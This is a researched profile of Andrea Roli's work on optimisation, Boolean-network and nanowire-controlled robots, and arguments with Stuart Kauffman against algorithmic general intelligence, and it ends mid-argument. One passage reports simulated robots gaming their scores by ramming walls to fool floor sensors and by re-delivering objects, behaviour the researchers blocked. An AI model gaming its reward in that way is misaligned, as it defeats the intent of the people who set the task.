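# Andrea Roli: research on complex systems and the case for limits on artificial general intelligence

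## Education, university posts and early work on optimisation

Andrea Roli is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna's Cesena campus, where he works on artificial intelligence and complex systems. A complex system, such as a living cell or an ant colony, has many interacting parts that together produce patterns no single part has and no central controller imposes. Roli writes most of his papers for specialists in search algorithms, network models or robots.

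Roli entered debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a more philosophical paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, in which Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no algorithm can reach AGI. They define an algorithm as any process that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run. AGI is a machine with the full range of abilities of natural intelligence, which they think includes choosing its own goals. Commenters on the forum LessWrong have disputed the argument in a thread called *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) have since applied related ideas to large language models in *Artificial intelligence*.

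Roli's background is more practical than these papers might suggest. For more than a decade, he mainly studied programs that search for good solutions to problems someone else has specified.

### Degrees and posts

Roli has a Laurea, the traditional Italian university degree, in electronic engineering and a PhD in computer science, both from Bologna, according to the University of Bologna's page *Andrea Roli*. His doctoral thesis was *Metaheuristics and structure in satisfiability problems* (2003). He was an assistant professor at the G. D'Annunzio University of Chieti-Pescara from May 2002 to September 2006. In October 2006 he moved to Bologna's Cesena campus, also as an assistant professor, and he has stayed there.

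Roli holds a permanent post, called "ricercatore confermato" in Italian. He obtained habilitations as associate professor in data processing systems in December 2013 and in computer science in January 2014. An Italian habilitation makes a scholar eligible for a rank but does not confer it, and the university still lists him as assistant professor.

He also collaborates with IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. He is a fellow of the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice and an external member of naXys, a centre for complex systems in Namur. The Brussels Institute for Advanced Studies (BrIAS) made him a senior fellow in February 2025. He has over 200 papers, according to the university's page.

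### How a search gets stuck, and how it gets out

His early work was in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement of discrete choices. Examples include timetabling and the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Blum and Roli (2003) define these problems formally in *Metaheuristics in Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. A problem has variables, a list of possible values for each, constraints on how the values may combine, and an objective function $f$ (also called a cost or evaluation function) that assigns a number to every permitted solution $s$. The task is to find a solution $s^*$ with $f(s^*) \le f(s)$ for every $s$.

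For many such problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Metaheuristics are general strategies for guiding a search towards good solutions, without guaranteeing the best one, when checking every possibility would take too long.

The simplest method to guide is local search. It starts from some solution, looks at the neighbours (the solutions one small change away), moves to a better one and repeats until no neighbour is better. It stops at a local minimum, which may be much worse than the best solution overall. Blum and Roli describe the results of this plain procedure as "usually quite unsatisfactory".

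Suppose a dispatcher wants to split parcels of 6, 5, 4 and 3 kilograms between two vans as equally as possible. Let $f$ be the difference between the loads, and let a move shift one parcel to the other van. With 6 and 4 in one van and 5 and 3 in the other, the loads are 10 and 8, so $f = 2$. Shifting the 6 gives $f = 10$, shifting the 4 gives 6, shifting the 5 gives 12 and shifting the 3 gives 8. Every move increases $f$, so plain local search stops, even though putting 6 and 3 in one van and 5 and 4 in the other would make the loads equal.

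Tabu search is a metaheuristic that can leave such a spot. It keeps a short list of recently visited solutions, forbids a return to them, and takes the best remaining neighbour even if that neighbour is worse than the present solution. Here it shifts the 4, which raises $f$ to 6, and from there shifting the 3 brings both loads to 9. (In so small a case the list does no work, because 0 beats the old value of 2 anyway. It matters when the way out takes several bad moves in a row, since without it the search would slide straight back after the first.)

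Simulated annealing relies on chance instead. It picks a neighbour $s'$ at random and accepts it if it is better. If it is no better, the algorithm still accepts it with probability

$$\exp\left(-\frac{f(s') - f(s)}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that generally falls as the search goes on. Shifting the 4-kilogram parcel raises $f$ by 4. At $T = 4$ the algorithm accepts that move about 37 per cent of the times it comes up, and at $T = 1$ less than 2 per cent. Early on, then, the search wanders, and later it behaves almost like plain local search. Some cooling schedules make the probability of finding the global minimum tend to 1, but Blum and Roli point out that they are too slow to use. Practitioners cool faster and lose the guarantee.

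Both methods must balance intensification (searching closely around good solutions) with diversification (moving to unexplored regions). Blum and Roli argue that most components of an algorithm do both, whereas researchers had often treated the two as opposing forces and labelled each component as one or the other. They place each component in a triangle whose corners stand for guidance by the objective function alone, guidance by some other function (such as a record of the search so far) and pure randomness. A longer tabu list, for instance, lies further from the objective-function corner. Even a random jump to a neighbouring solution intensifies the search a little, they say, because neighbours in practical problems tend to have similar objective-function values. They offer the scheme as a possible first step towards designing metaheuristics systematically, which seems about right because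 it rests on conceptual analysis and not on experiments.

The survey also treats a search as a dynamical system. The algorithm starts in one state, moves through others and, if it is simple enough, settles into an attractor, which is either a single state or a repeating cycle of states.

### Changing many variables at once

The earliest paper on Roli's university publication list is *Solving the Satisfiability Problem Through Boolean Networks* (1999), written with Michela Milano. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make every clause true. Roli and Milano turned each formula into a Boolean network, a set of on/off nodes that each follow a logical rule, and proved that the states in which the network no longer changes correspond one to one with the formula's solutions. Running the network until it reaches one of these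 states therefore gives a solution.

When all the nodes updated together, the method did no better than guessing and checking. One problem can be seen in a formula with the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y", when both variables start as false. The first clause fails, and changing either variable alone would satisfy it. But each node's rule treats the other variable's current value as fixed, so both switch to true. The second clause then fails, both switch back, and the network alternates forever.

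Updating the nodes one at a time removed these fixed cycles, as did letting each node skip most of its updates at random. Roli and Milano then compared both versions with GSAT, an established local search program, and called the outcome disappointing. In one set of 200 formulas, neither version solved any within the time limit, while GSAT solved them all in a median time of under half a second. The networks did better than GSAT on loosely constrained formulas, those with fewer than three clauses per variable. In one such set, the faster version took a median of 670 milliseconds against GSAT's 1,432. Roli and Milano attributed the overall gap to their networks searching blindly, whereas GSAT uses a heuristic to guide its search.

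The networks did not become competitive with GSAT, but Roli continued to study how many variables to change at once. In the mid-1990s, Macready, Siapas and Kauffman, the biologist who later became Roli's co-author, had found in *Criticality and Parallelism in Combinatorial Optimization* that as a local search makes more of its moves in parallel, its solutions first improve and then abruptly become no better than those of random search. Roli and Blum (2001) looked for the effect in MAX-SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They divided the variables into subsets, searched the subsets in parallel while treating the variables outside each one as fixed, and found a level of parallelism at which performance peaked.

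*Criticality and Parallelism in Structured SAT Instances* (Roli, 2002) reports that structured formulas also have an optimal number of parallel moves, and that an uneven spread of connections among the variables strongly affected it. In a 2003 seminar at IRIDIA, *Problem Structure and Search*, Roli reported that this number tends to be lower where the variables are more densely connected. The two-variable formula suggests the same, since variables that share more clauses have more chances to undo each other's repairs.

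### Hybrid metaheuristics

Blum and Roli ended their survey by arguing for combining methods. Genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by recombining a population of solutions, are good at locating promising regions. Methods that follow a single solution, such as tabu search, are better at exploring a region closely. A genetic algorithm that runs a local search on each new solution has some of both strengths. Other hybrids pair a metaheuristic with an exact method, for example by using the exact method to search a very large neighbourhood that the metaheuristic could only sample.

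Roli co-founded a workshop series on such combinations, called Hybrid Metaheuristics, and edited the proceedings of the first meeting with Blum and Michael Sampels. That meeting took place in Valencia on 22 and 23 August 2004, according to the *HM 2004* entry in the bibliographic database dblp. A later announcement from EURO, the association of European operational research societies, lists ten workshops up to the one in Plymouth in 2016.

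According to a second survey that Roli co-wrote, *Hybrid metaheuristics in combinatorial optimization* (Blum, Puchinger and colleagues, 2011), the communities behind the various metaheuristics worked for two decades with little contact and disregarded existing knowledge from operations research. They began combining methods only once the pure ones had reached their limits. Blum and colleagues also caution that a hybrid that works well on some problems may do badly on others, and that general lessons are hard to draw.

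### What a benchmark can settle

The caution follows from the kind of evidence the field produces. A typical paper runs an algorithm on a set of benchmark problems and reports how good its solutions were, how long it took and how competing algorithms did on the same set. The results are solid evidence about those problems but weaker evidence about others. Sometimes researchers must also build the benchmark themselves. Roli (2005) wrote a procedure for generating SAT formulas with a "small-world" pattern of connections, like that of a friendship network, and then tested local search on them. Researchers in the field also worried about standards of reporting. In the call for the fourth workshop, Universität Dortmund's *HM 2007* (2007), the organisers asked for negative results, which they said metaheuristics research had often ignored.

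Better benchmarks would still not test whether the evaluation function is the right one, because every comparison of this kind takes it as given. The dispatcher decided that equal loads were the goal. If the 6-kilogram and 3-kilogram parcels had to go to opposite ends of the city, the even split would be a poor plan, but searching under $f$ would not reveal this.

Some metaheuristics do alter the function as they run, which might look like an exception. Guided Local Search, one of the methods in the 2003 survey, replaces $f$ with

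$$f'(s) = f(s) + \lambda \sum_i p_i I_i(s),$$

where $I_i(s)$ is 1 if the solution has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the penalty on that feature and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalties. When the search gets stuck, the algorithm raises penalties on features of the solution where it stopped, until that solution no longer looks attractive. So the program does rewrite its own criterion. It does so, however, as a detour towards low values of the original $f$, and a person has chosen $f$, the features and the rule for penalising them.

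The first problem that Roli and colleagues list for general AI in their 2022 paper is choosing "an appropriate metric for success (a cost or evaluation function)". Roli's optimisation work cannot show whether a machine could make that choice for itself, because such work begins after someone has chosen the metric.

The University of Bologna now describes constrained optimisation and hybrid metaheuristics as topics he formerly worked on. He moved from them to complex systems gradually. The CSAuthors bibliography *Andrea Roli* lists work by him on cellular automata, grids of simple interacting units, as early as 2002, and on optimisation problems in genetics as late as 2012. In 2011 he began to combine the two fields, using genetic algorithms and local search to design Boolean networks, some of them as controllers for robots.

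## Experiments with Boolean networks and robots

Roli's 1999 work used Boolean networks to search for solutions to logical formulas. From 2011 he also used them to control robots. They appealed to him as controllers because a network with a very short description can behave in complicated ways.

### How a Boolean network runs

A Boolean network has $N$ nodes. Each node $i$ has a value $x_i$ of 0 (off) or 1 (on), receives inputs from $K$ nodes and follows a Boolean function $f_i$, a table that gives an output for each of the $2^K$ possible combinations of inputs. In the standard version all the nodes update at once:

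$$x_i(t+1) = f_i\big(x_{i_1}(t), \dots, x_{i_K}(t)\big).$$

Kauffman introduced these networks in 1969 as a model of gene regulation, in which each node stands for a gene.

In a simple Boolean network with three nodes, each takes the other two as inputs. Node 1 turns on if nodes 2 and 3 are both on. Node 2 turns on if node 1 or node 3 is on, and node 3 turns on if node 1 or node 2 is on. Suppose the network starts at 100, with only node 1 on. Node 1 receives two 0s and turns off, while nodes 2 and 3 each receive a 1 and turn on, giving 011. Both of node 1's inputs are now on, so the next state is 111, and the network stays there.

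The state 111 is therefore an attractor, and five of the eight possible states end up in it. The state 000 is another, which no other state reaches. The remaining two states, 001 and 010, lead to each other in a cycle. Every network of this kind eventually reaches an attractor, because it has only $2^N$ states and each has exactly one successor. Biologists who use the model often interpret attractors as cell types, since a liver cell and a skin cell have the same genes but different stable patterns of activity.

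### Criticality

Suppose someone flips one node in a large random network and counts how many nodes differ from the undisturbed run one step later. The flipped node feeds $K$ others on average. Each of those now uses a different row of its table, and the outputs in two rows differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that an entry in the table is 1. The expected number of differing nodes is therefore

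$$\lambda = 2p(1-p)K.$$

Disturbances tend to die out if $\lambda$ is below 1, and researchers call the network ordered, while above 1 they spread and the network is chaotic. The network is critical when $2p(1-p)K = 1$, as it is for $K = 2$ and $p = 0.5$. Most of Roli's robot experiments use $K = 3$, for which the critical values of $p$ are about 0.21 and 0.79. Such a network is ordered at $p = 0.1$ ($\lambda = 0.54$) and chaotic at $p = 0.5$ ($\lambda = 1.5$). For an individual network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by flipping nodes and counting the resulting differences. This estimate is called the Derrida coefficient.

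According to the criticality hypothesis, systems near this boundary best combine robustness with the ability to adapt. An ordered network hardly reacts to its surroundings, and a chaotic one reacts unreliably. Some of the evidence comes from cells. Shmulevich, Kauffman and Aldana found that the gene network of HeLa cells, a human cancer cell line, was ordered or critical but not chaotic. Roli and his colleagues later asked whether criticality also helps robots, but first they had to show that a Boolean network could control one.

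### A task that needs memory

Roli, Manfroni and colleagues (2011), in *Boolean network robotics*, put a robot in a one-metre-square arena with a light in one corner. The robot had to approach the light until someone clapped, and then move away from it. The sound sensor registered the clap for only one step and then read 0 again, so a controller that reacted only to current readings could not select the right direction. The network had to keep a trace of the clap in its own state.

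The network had 20 nodes, each with three inputs. At every step the program overwrote five nodes with sensor readings (one for sound and four for the direction of the light), updated the whole network once and read two other nodes to control the wheels. Each wheel either stood still or turned at a fixed speed.

A stochastic local search designed the rules, while the random wiring stayed as it was. Twenty tables of eight entries contain 160 zeros and ones. The search flipped one of these at random, tested the new network in simulation and kept the change if the error was no worse. The error was in effect

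$$E = \alpha\,(1 - c_{\text{before}}) + (1-\alpha)(1 - c_{\text{after}}),$$

where $c_{\text{before}}$ and $c_{\text{after}}$ are the fractions of steps, before and after the clap, in which the robot moved in the right direction, and $\alpha$ weights the two parts. Each search made 25,000 attempts. The first 5,000 involved no clap, so that the robot could learn to approach the light before it had to learn to leave it. The simulator also spun the robot through a random angle during each trial, which forced it to correct its course.

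Of 30 searches, each starting from a different random network, four produced a controller that did both parts of the task. Three of these had a median error below 0.11 when tested from new starting positions. In the other 26 searches, the robot learned only to approach the light and had an error of around 0.5, the score for a robot that never turns back if the two parts count equally. Roli and colleagues then put the best network on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot designed for teaching. The robot managed the task from several starting positions and corrected its course when someone moved it, though they give no success rate for these trials.

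The experiment shows that a network of 20 nodes can store the fact that a clap has happened and use it to steer a robot, and that a very simple search can sometimes find such a network. The researchers defined success, and the search used their definition to accept or reject every change.

A follow-up by Roli, Villani and colleagues, *Dynamical Properties of Artificially Evolved Boolean Network Robots* (2015), examined the networks' internal dynamics. The best networks kept the behaviour they had learned first while acquiring the second, by combining simple behaviours. Their complexity also rose during training. According to a survey by Roli's colleague Michele Braccini, *Applications of Biological Cell Models in Robotics* (2017), the successful networks had more fixed points (single-state attractors) than the unsuccessful ones.

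### Adapting while the robot runs

The 2011 robot could not change its controller after training. In online adaptation, a robot keeps changing its controller while it operates. Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, a doctoral thesis that Roli supervised, gives the practical reason for online adaptation: robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled places because they cannot deal with unexpected situations.

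Braccini, Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity*, tried a version that left the network itself alone. They generated a random network and let the robot change only which nodes its 24 proximity sensors fed into. Their model was phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of organisms with the same genes to develop differently in different environments. The network plays the part of the genes here, and the robot's behaviour is what develops. (A conference version by the same three authors followed in 2022, according to the University of Bologna's *Publications* page for Roli.)

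The simulated robot had to drive round a box in a walled arena without hitting anything. Every 120 seconds it reconnected between one and six sensors at random, and it kept the new arrangement only if its score improved. Because each wheel was either on or off, the formula for the score at each step reduces to

$$F = (1 - q)\,w_L\,w_R.$$

Here $q$ is the strongest reading from any proximity sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_L$ and $w_R$ are each 1 if that wheel is rotating and 0 if not. The robot scores only when both wheels are rotating, and it scores more the farther it is from obstacles. Since it has to turn sometimes, Braccini and colleagues counted an average above 0.7 as good.

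They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of two network sizes and five values of $p$. Critical networks with $p = 0.21$ did best. Among networks of 1,000 nodes, their lead over every other setting was statistically significant, but among networks of 100 nodes they did not differ significantly from chaotic ones. Networks with $p = 0.79$ did badly, although they are equally critical. Braccini and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, in which a 1 meant an obstacle. When they reversed the encoding, the two critical settings swapped places. So criticality was not enough, and the network also had to suit the way its inputs were encoded.

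*On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots* (Braccini, Roli and colleagues, 2022), a larger simulation study, compared this rewiring with changes to the network itself. It used three tasks: avoiding obstacles, avoiding them while staying in an assigned zone, and carrying virtual objects from one zone to another. Some robots changed only their links to sensors and motors, some mutated 1 per cent of the network's table entries and connections at a time, and some did both. Each setting had 50 runs with ten robots, and each robot had 500 periods of 80 seconds to improve.

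Critical networks took the first four places in every task when ranked by average progress over the whole run. Changing only the links ranked first in two of the three tasks. This supports the idea that a random critical network already contains a wide range of usable behaviour, which the robot can reach by changing how it connects to the network. Critical networks had a less clear advantage when ranked by each robot's best score, as ordered networks were often about as good.

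Ordered networks that mutated also drifted towards criticality. Random mutation alone would push them in that direction, because it moves $p$ towards 0.5. But in Braccini and colleagues' model of mutation without selection, the networks had become fully chaotic by about the 200th period. The robots' networks did not, probably because selection for a good score prevented it. The researchers had again written the scoring rules. In the carrying task, for instance, a robot gained 50 points for a correct pick-up and lost 100 for putting an object down in the wrong place.

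### Controllers made of silver wire

Roli's group eventually wants to control robots too small to carry an ordinary computer. One candidate for the controller is the nanowire network, a tangle of microscopic silver wires on an insulating surface. A voltage across a junction between two wires draws silver into the gap, forming a bridge that makes the junction conduct better. The bridge slowly dissolves when the voltage stops, so the network has a short-term memory of recent signals. No two networks are alike and nobody can rewire one after it is made. A solution trained on one network therefore will not transfer to the next, which makes online adaptation of the links a good fit for this hardware.

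In *Online Adaptation of Robots Controlled by Nanowire Networks*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2023) tested the idea on 250 simulated networks, each with 300 rounds of adaptation. They compared robots that modified their best arrangement so far with robots that tried a new random arrangement every time. Modification worked better in all three tasks, but only slightly in obstacle avoidance, where so many arrangements work that random guessing soon finds one. The gap was widest in a T-shaped maze, where the colour of the floor at the start indicates which way to turn at the end.

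A second simulation study, *On the Performance of Online Adaptation of Robots Controlled by Nanowire Networks* (Baldini, Roli and Braccini, 2023), measured performance over the robot's whole life, because a robot that does well only once is of little use. It used 150 networks and two tasks, the maze and foraging. In the maze, the worst robot that modified its best arrangement had a higher lifetime score than the median robot that guessed. In foraging, more than a quarter of the modifying robots beat the best guesser. Guessing occasionally found a better arrangement for a single trial, probably because the modifying robots sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, as in the parcel example.

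In preliminary runs, some robots earned points in ways nobody intended. In the maze task, robots scored for time spent on a floor of the opposite colour to the one they started on. Some learned to ram a wall, which made them bounce in the simulator and lifted the floor sensor until it gave the same reading as it would over a white floor. In the foraging task, robots learned to deliver an object, grab it back just before the simulator removed it, and deliver it again. Baldini and colleagues were "amazed" by these behaviours and blocked them before the final experiments.

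The researchers describe the scoring function as "intrinsic" to the robot because the robot computes it from its own sensors, without an outside judge. This is a real engineering advantage, since such a robot could go on adapting where nobody is watching. But the robots had only the score to go by. Ramming a wall scored well, although the researchers could see that it was not what they had meant to reward.

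### Staying stable instead of scoring points

In a later study, *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) gave the robot no task. They started from homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep vital quantities such as body temperature within a safe range. Their robot, more abstract than the earlier ones, is a Boolean network of 100 nodes linked to a second network of 50 nodes that represents the environment. Three of the robot's nodes receive signals from the environment, three act on it and three are "essential" nodes, which in a physical robot might represent something like its energy level.

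The researchers first ran the robot's network in isolation and recorded the average value of each essential node. They then connected it to an environment, which usually disturbed those averages. The robot could change which of its nodes acted on the environment, which parts of the environment they acted on, or both. It kept a change if the essential nodes' averages were then no farther from their original values than before. Performance was the proportion by which this distance shrank, averaged over ten environments.

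Some solutions made use of the surroundings. In one, a critical network settled on a constant output, which the environment turned into an oscillating signal at the sensors. The oscillation brought the essential nodes close to their target averages.

Changing both things at once worked best, but the results for different kinds of network are harder to interpret. Ordered networks did not improve. In a first set of trials, chaotic networks reduced the distance by an average of 31 per cent and critical ones by only 19 per cent. Braccini and colleagues then tested 500 networks of each kind. Of the critical networks, 266 improved, 173 were disturbed but did not improve, and the environments did not disturb the other 61. The 266 that improved did so by an average of 38 per cent, against 31 per cent for the chaotic networks. The best critical networks recovered completely, while no chaotic network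 recovered by more than 66 per cent.

Braccini and colleagues take this as support for the criticality hypothesis, because evolution could select the best from a varied population. That is a fair argument about populations, but the 38 per cent leaves out the critical networks that failed. If those count as zero, the average for all 500 is about 20 per cent, so anyone picking one network at random would do better with a chaotic one.

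This experiment leaves more to the robot than the others do. The target values came from the network's own undisturbed activity, so nobody chose them. But the researchers decided that returning to those values counted as success, designated the essential nodes and wrote the rule for accepting a change. The robot could not let an essential node drift for the sake of something else. The study therefore shows that a network can find its own means of staying stable in an unfamiliar environment, but it cannot show whether a machine could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

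### Do coupled networks become critical?

If criticality is useful, natural selection may explain how living things come to have it. Braccini, Baldini and Roli (2025), in *Cell–Cell Interactions*, suggest that contact between cells may also contribute. They made one or two copies of a random 20-node network and linked the networks through one to four nodes, so that a node in one took its value from a node in another. They examined 100 samples for each arrangement, with ordered, critical and chaotic networks.

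The isolated ordered, critical and chaotic networks had median Derrida coefficients of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively. When networks were linked, the coefficients of the ordered and chaotic ones moved towards 1, and moved closer with more links, while those of the critical ones stayed at about 1. Linked networks also had many more attractors than single networks of the same total size. Braccini and colleagues conjecture that criticality may be a "stable meta-attractor", a condition towards which interacting networks tend even without selection.

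Some of the shift may come from the way the group linked the networks. A node that copies another passes on every change in that node exactly once, so its own coefficient is 1. If 4 of the 20 nodes in each chaotic network become copiers, and copying takes one time step like any other update, this alone lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.4. The same effect raises the average in ordered networks. Links that combined several signals, as a real cell's receptors may do, would be a stronger test. The group plans to study larger networks and tissue-like arrangements.

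### From simulated cells to chemical ones

The robots run a model of the cell in software. Roli has also worked with chemists and philosophers on the idea of building the controller out of chemicals. *Wetware network-based AI* (Damiano, Fleres and colleagues, 2026), which Roli co-wrote, proposes making simple artificial agents from synthetic chemical networks. The paper presents a "programmatic framework" and a roadmap, and does not report an experiment. The approach is meant to complement robots and software neural networks, not replace them.

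An earlier opinion paper, *Recurrent neural networks in synthetic cells* (Braccini, Collinson and colleagues, 2023), describes a possible design in more detail. The neural network would be built inside a synthetic cell, a tiny membrane-bound compartment that researchers assemble from molecules such as lipids, DNA and enzymes. It would be built from the signalling proteins that bacteria use to sense their surroundings. Sensor proteins would form the input layer, the proteins they activate the middle layer, and genes the output. Braccini and colleagues described the basic design as plausible but "still not realized".

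Their main addition is recurrence. If one of the network's products affects the sensors or other proteins that helped to make it, the cell's next state depends on its present state as well as on its environment. The cell then has a kind of memory, as the 2011 robot did after the clap. Such a network needs constant energy, because a closed chemical system would run down to equilibrium and stop. They suggest powering it with light, through components that other groups have already built into synthetic cells.

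Braccini and colleagues hope that recurrence would give the cell a minimal form of autonomy, meaning that its environment only partly determines what it does. To measure this, they propose putting the cells in many different conditions and looking for patterns of behaviour that persist in all of them. They also require the cell to respond to outside signals, because an inert object would behave the same way everywhere too. A cell could meet both requirements, and so have some independence from its surroundings, without choosing any goal of its own.

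## Theoretical work with Stuart Kauffman on evolution and novelty

In Roli's robot experiments, a researcher decided beforehand what the robot could sense and do, and which features its surroundings had. In his theoretical papers with Stuart Kauffman, Roli argues that evolution has no such fixed frame. Living things keep creating new possibilities that Roli and Kauffman call "unprestatable", meaning that nobody could specify them in advance. This is a stronger claim than saying that they are hard to predict.

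### A collaboration that dates from 2020

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman is known for arguing, notably in *The Origins of Order* (1993), that self-organisation matters as much in evolution as natural selection. Roli had used Boolean networks, which Kauffman invented, since 1999, but their earliest known joint publications date from 2020. One is the robot study on phenotypic plasticity that they wrote with Braccini. The other, *Emergence of Organisms* (Roli and Kauffman, 2020), lists what an artificial organism would need to keep evolving: a body, a way of telling good from bad, sensors and actuators that can evolve, and a control policy that can change.

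Kauffman had much of the theory before his papers with Roli. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argued in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that biological uses are indefinite and have no order, and that no law entails how the biosphere evolves. The papers with Roli added an argument about set theory. Kauffman and Roli posted the first version of *The World Is Not a Theorem* on 1 January 2021, and *Entropy* published the paper that November.

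They also posted *What Is Consciousness?* in 2021. In the journal version, Kauffman and Roli (2023) extend their conclusion to computers and propose that the mind is partly quantum. They base the quantum claim on reports of telepathy and of random-number generators behaving oddly during major public events, evidence that few scientists accept. The set-theory argument does not depend on that evidence. *A third transition in science?* (2023), also by Kauffman and Roli, presents the loss of a fixed space of possibilities as a change on the scale of Newton's physics and quantum mechanics. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the argument.

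### Affordances

All these papers start from the concept of an affordance, a term Kauffman and Roli take from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is a use or obstacle that something presents to an agent with goals, or in their wording "the use of X to accomplish Y". For example, a low chest of drawers gives a mouse somewhere to hide, but is an obstacle to a cat chasing the mouse. Affordances therefore depend on both the object and the agent, and can't be identified from a list of objects alone.

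Roli and Kauffman give the example of robots that sweep a floor with bumps near the charging sockets. No robot has a sensor for bumps, but one hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit over the bumps. It can now find the sockets faster, so the dent has become a bump detector, although nobody designed it as one. If the dent came from a heritable mutation, selection could spread it.

Roli and Kauffman think this could not happen in an ordinary simulator, whose programmer has already specified every property of every object. They exclude exploits of programming errors because, in their view, these surprise a designer only when the designer does not fully know the simulator. This exclusion would cover the robots that later learned to ram a wall to fool their floor sensors, which might otherwise seem to be a counterexample.

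Their main biological example is the swim bladder, which fish use to control their depth. Palaeontologists believe it evolved from lungs. Water got into an air-filled lung, and the ratio of air to water then let the fish sense whether it was neutrally buoyant. Biologists call it an exaptation when a trait acquires a new use in this way. Flight feathers, which first kept animals warm, are another example.

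### Wholes that make their own parts

A lung can gain a function only because it belongs to an organism that has to stay alive. Kauffman calls an organism a "Kantian whole", meaning that its parts exist for and by means of the whole. A heart, for example, keeps an animal alive, and animals that survive pass on hearts. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, Kauffman points out that a crystal is not a Kantian whole, because its atoms would exist without it.

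Kauffman and Roli also use the idea to define a part's function as whichever of its effects sustain the whole. The heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. Kant was more cautious. According to *Understanding organisms by intuiting life*, he thought that people must judge organisms as purposive to understand them but cannot attribute that purpose to nature itself.

The simplest example in *A third transition in science?* is a laboratory system of nine peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Peptide 1 catalyses the joining of two fragments into a new copy of peptide 2. Peptide 2 does the same for peptide 3, and so on until peptide 9 helps to make peptide 1. The experimenters supply the fragments, and the set reproduces itself as a whole even though no single peptide copies itself.

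Kauffman calls this catalytic closure because the system contains a catalyst for every reaction that needs one. The peptides also have constraint closure. Each one holds two fragments in place, which channels chemical energy into building the next peptide, so the system builds the structures that direct its energy.

Both are related to organizational closure, the property of a system whose parts produce and maintain one another. Sergio Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace the idea's history in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, which Rubin drafted and Roli reviewed and edited. In the 1950s the cybernetician Ross Ashby described systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". The psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1967 that an organism must exchange matter with its surroundings and also form a closed cycle, because otherwise no lasting system would exist to make the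 exchange. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela then developed the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a cell's reactions make the components that carry out those reactions.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar idea by considering a regress. If an enzyme makes a product, something must make the enzyme, something else must make that, and so on. He ended the regress by supposing that an organism produces all of its own makers. Kauffman introduced catalytic closure in 1986, and in 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio described organisms as sets of constraints that maintain one another.

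Rubin and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can fully describe organizational closure, though computers can simulate aspects of it. But they class Kauffman's catalytic closure as computable and do not count it as full organizational closure, so by their standard the nine peptides do not demonstrate a limit on computation.

Part of their case relies on Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They argue that checking whether a self-producing system closes all its loops in a finite time would require solving this "halting problem". At most, that shows that no single test works for every possible system. It might still be possible to simulate a particular cell, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. Rubin and colleagues themselves call these conclusions provisional.

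### The adjacent possible

New functions also change what can evolve next. Kauffman calls the opportunities within reach of the present state the "adjacent possible". Swim bladders in fish, for instance, created a new place for parasites to live, and some worms now live in the bladders of eels. Selection did not shape the bladder as a home for worms. In the terms of Longo and his co-authors, the bladder enabled the worms' way of life but did not cause it.

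Kauffman and Roli contrast evolution with billiards. The edges of the table fix every position the balls can have, and the possible positions and momenta together form a phase space. Given the laws of motion and a starting state, a physicist can deduce where the balls will go. Kauffman and Roli call this method the Newtonian paradigm. Quantum mechanics falls within it too, because its equations describe how probabilities change over a space of possibilities fixed beforehand. They argue that in evolution the space itself changes; for example, blood pressure became a relevant variable only once there were hearts.

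They also argue that the universe has had time to try only a minute share of what is physically possible. A protein 200 amino acids long can have any of 20 amino acids at each position, which gives

$$20^{200} \approx 10^{260}$$

possible sequences. They take the universe to be $10^{17}$ seconds old and to contain $10^{80}$ particles, and they generously let each particle make one protein in every $10^{-43}$ seconds, the shortest meaningful interval of time. That comes to

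$$10^{17} \times 10^{43} \times 10^{80} = 10^{140}$$

proteins so far. Making every sequence once would therefore take about $10^{120}$ times the age of the universe. The paper prints $10^{37}$, which does not follow from its own figures, but the conclusion survives because the correct shortfall is far larger.

The calculation shows why the existence of something as complex as a heart needs an explanation, which Kauffman and Roli find in its function. It does not show that possibilities are unprestatable, because the $10^{260}$ sequences form a well-defined set that a written rule can generate. The rule does not specify what each protein might be useful for.

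### Why uses might not form a set

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli argue that the uses of an object do not form a set. A set is a collection of things, and mathematicians can build numbers, equations and geometry out of sets.

They first observe that any object has many physical features, each of which might be useful. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down paper or crack coconuts on its corners. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear fish. The owner of the spear can then rent it out for 5 per cent of the catch.

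From such examples they draw three premises. First, the number of uses is indefinite, meaning that nobody can give a specific number or establish that it is infinite. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what uses the next thousand years will bring. Second, the uses have no order, since cracking coconuts does not come before or after holding down paper. Third, nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not reveal that it can open a coconut.

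Kauffman and Roli then turn to the axiom of extensionality, a basic rule of set theory under which two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members:

$$A = B \iff \forall x\,(x \in A \leftrightarrow x \in B).$$

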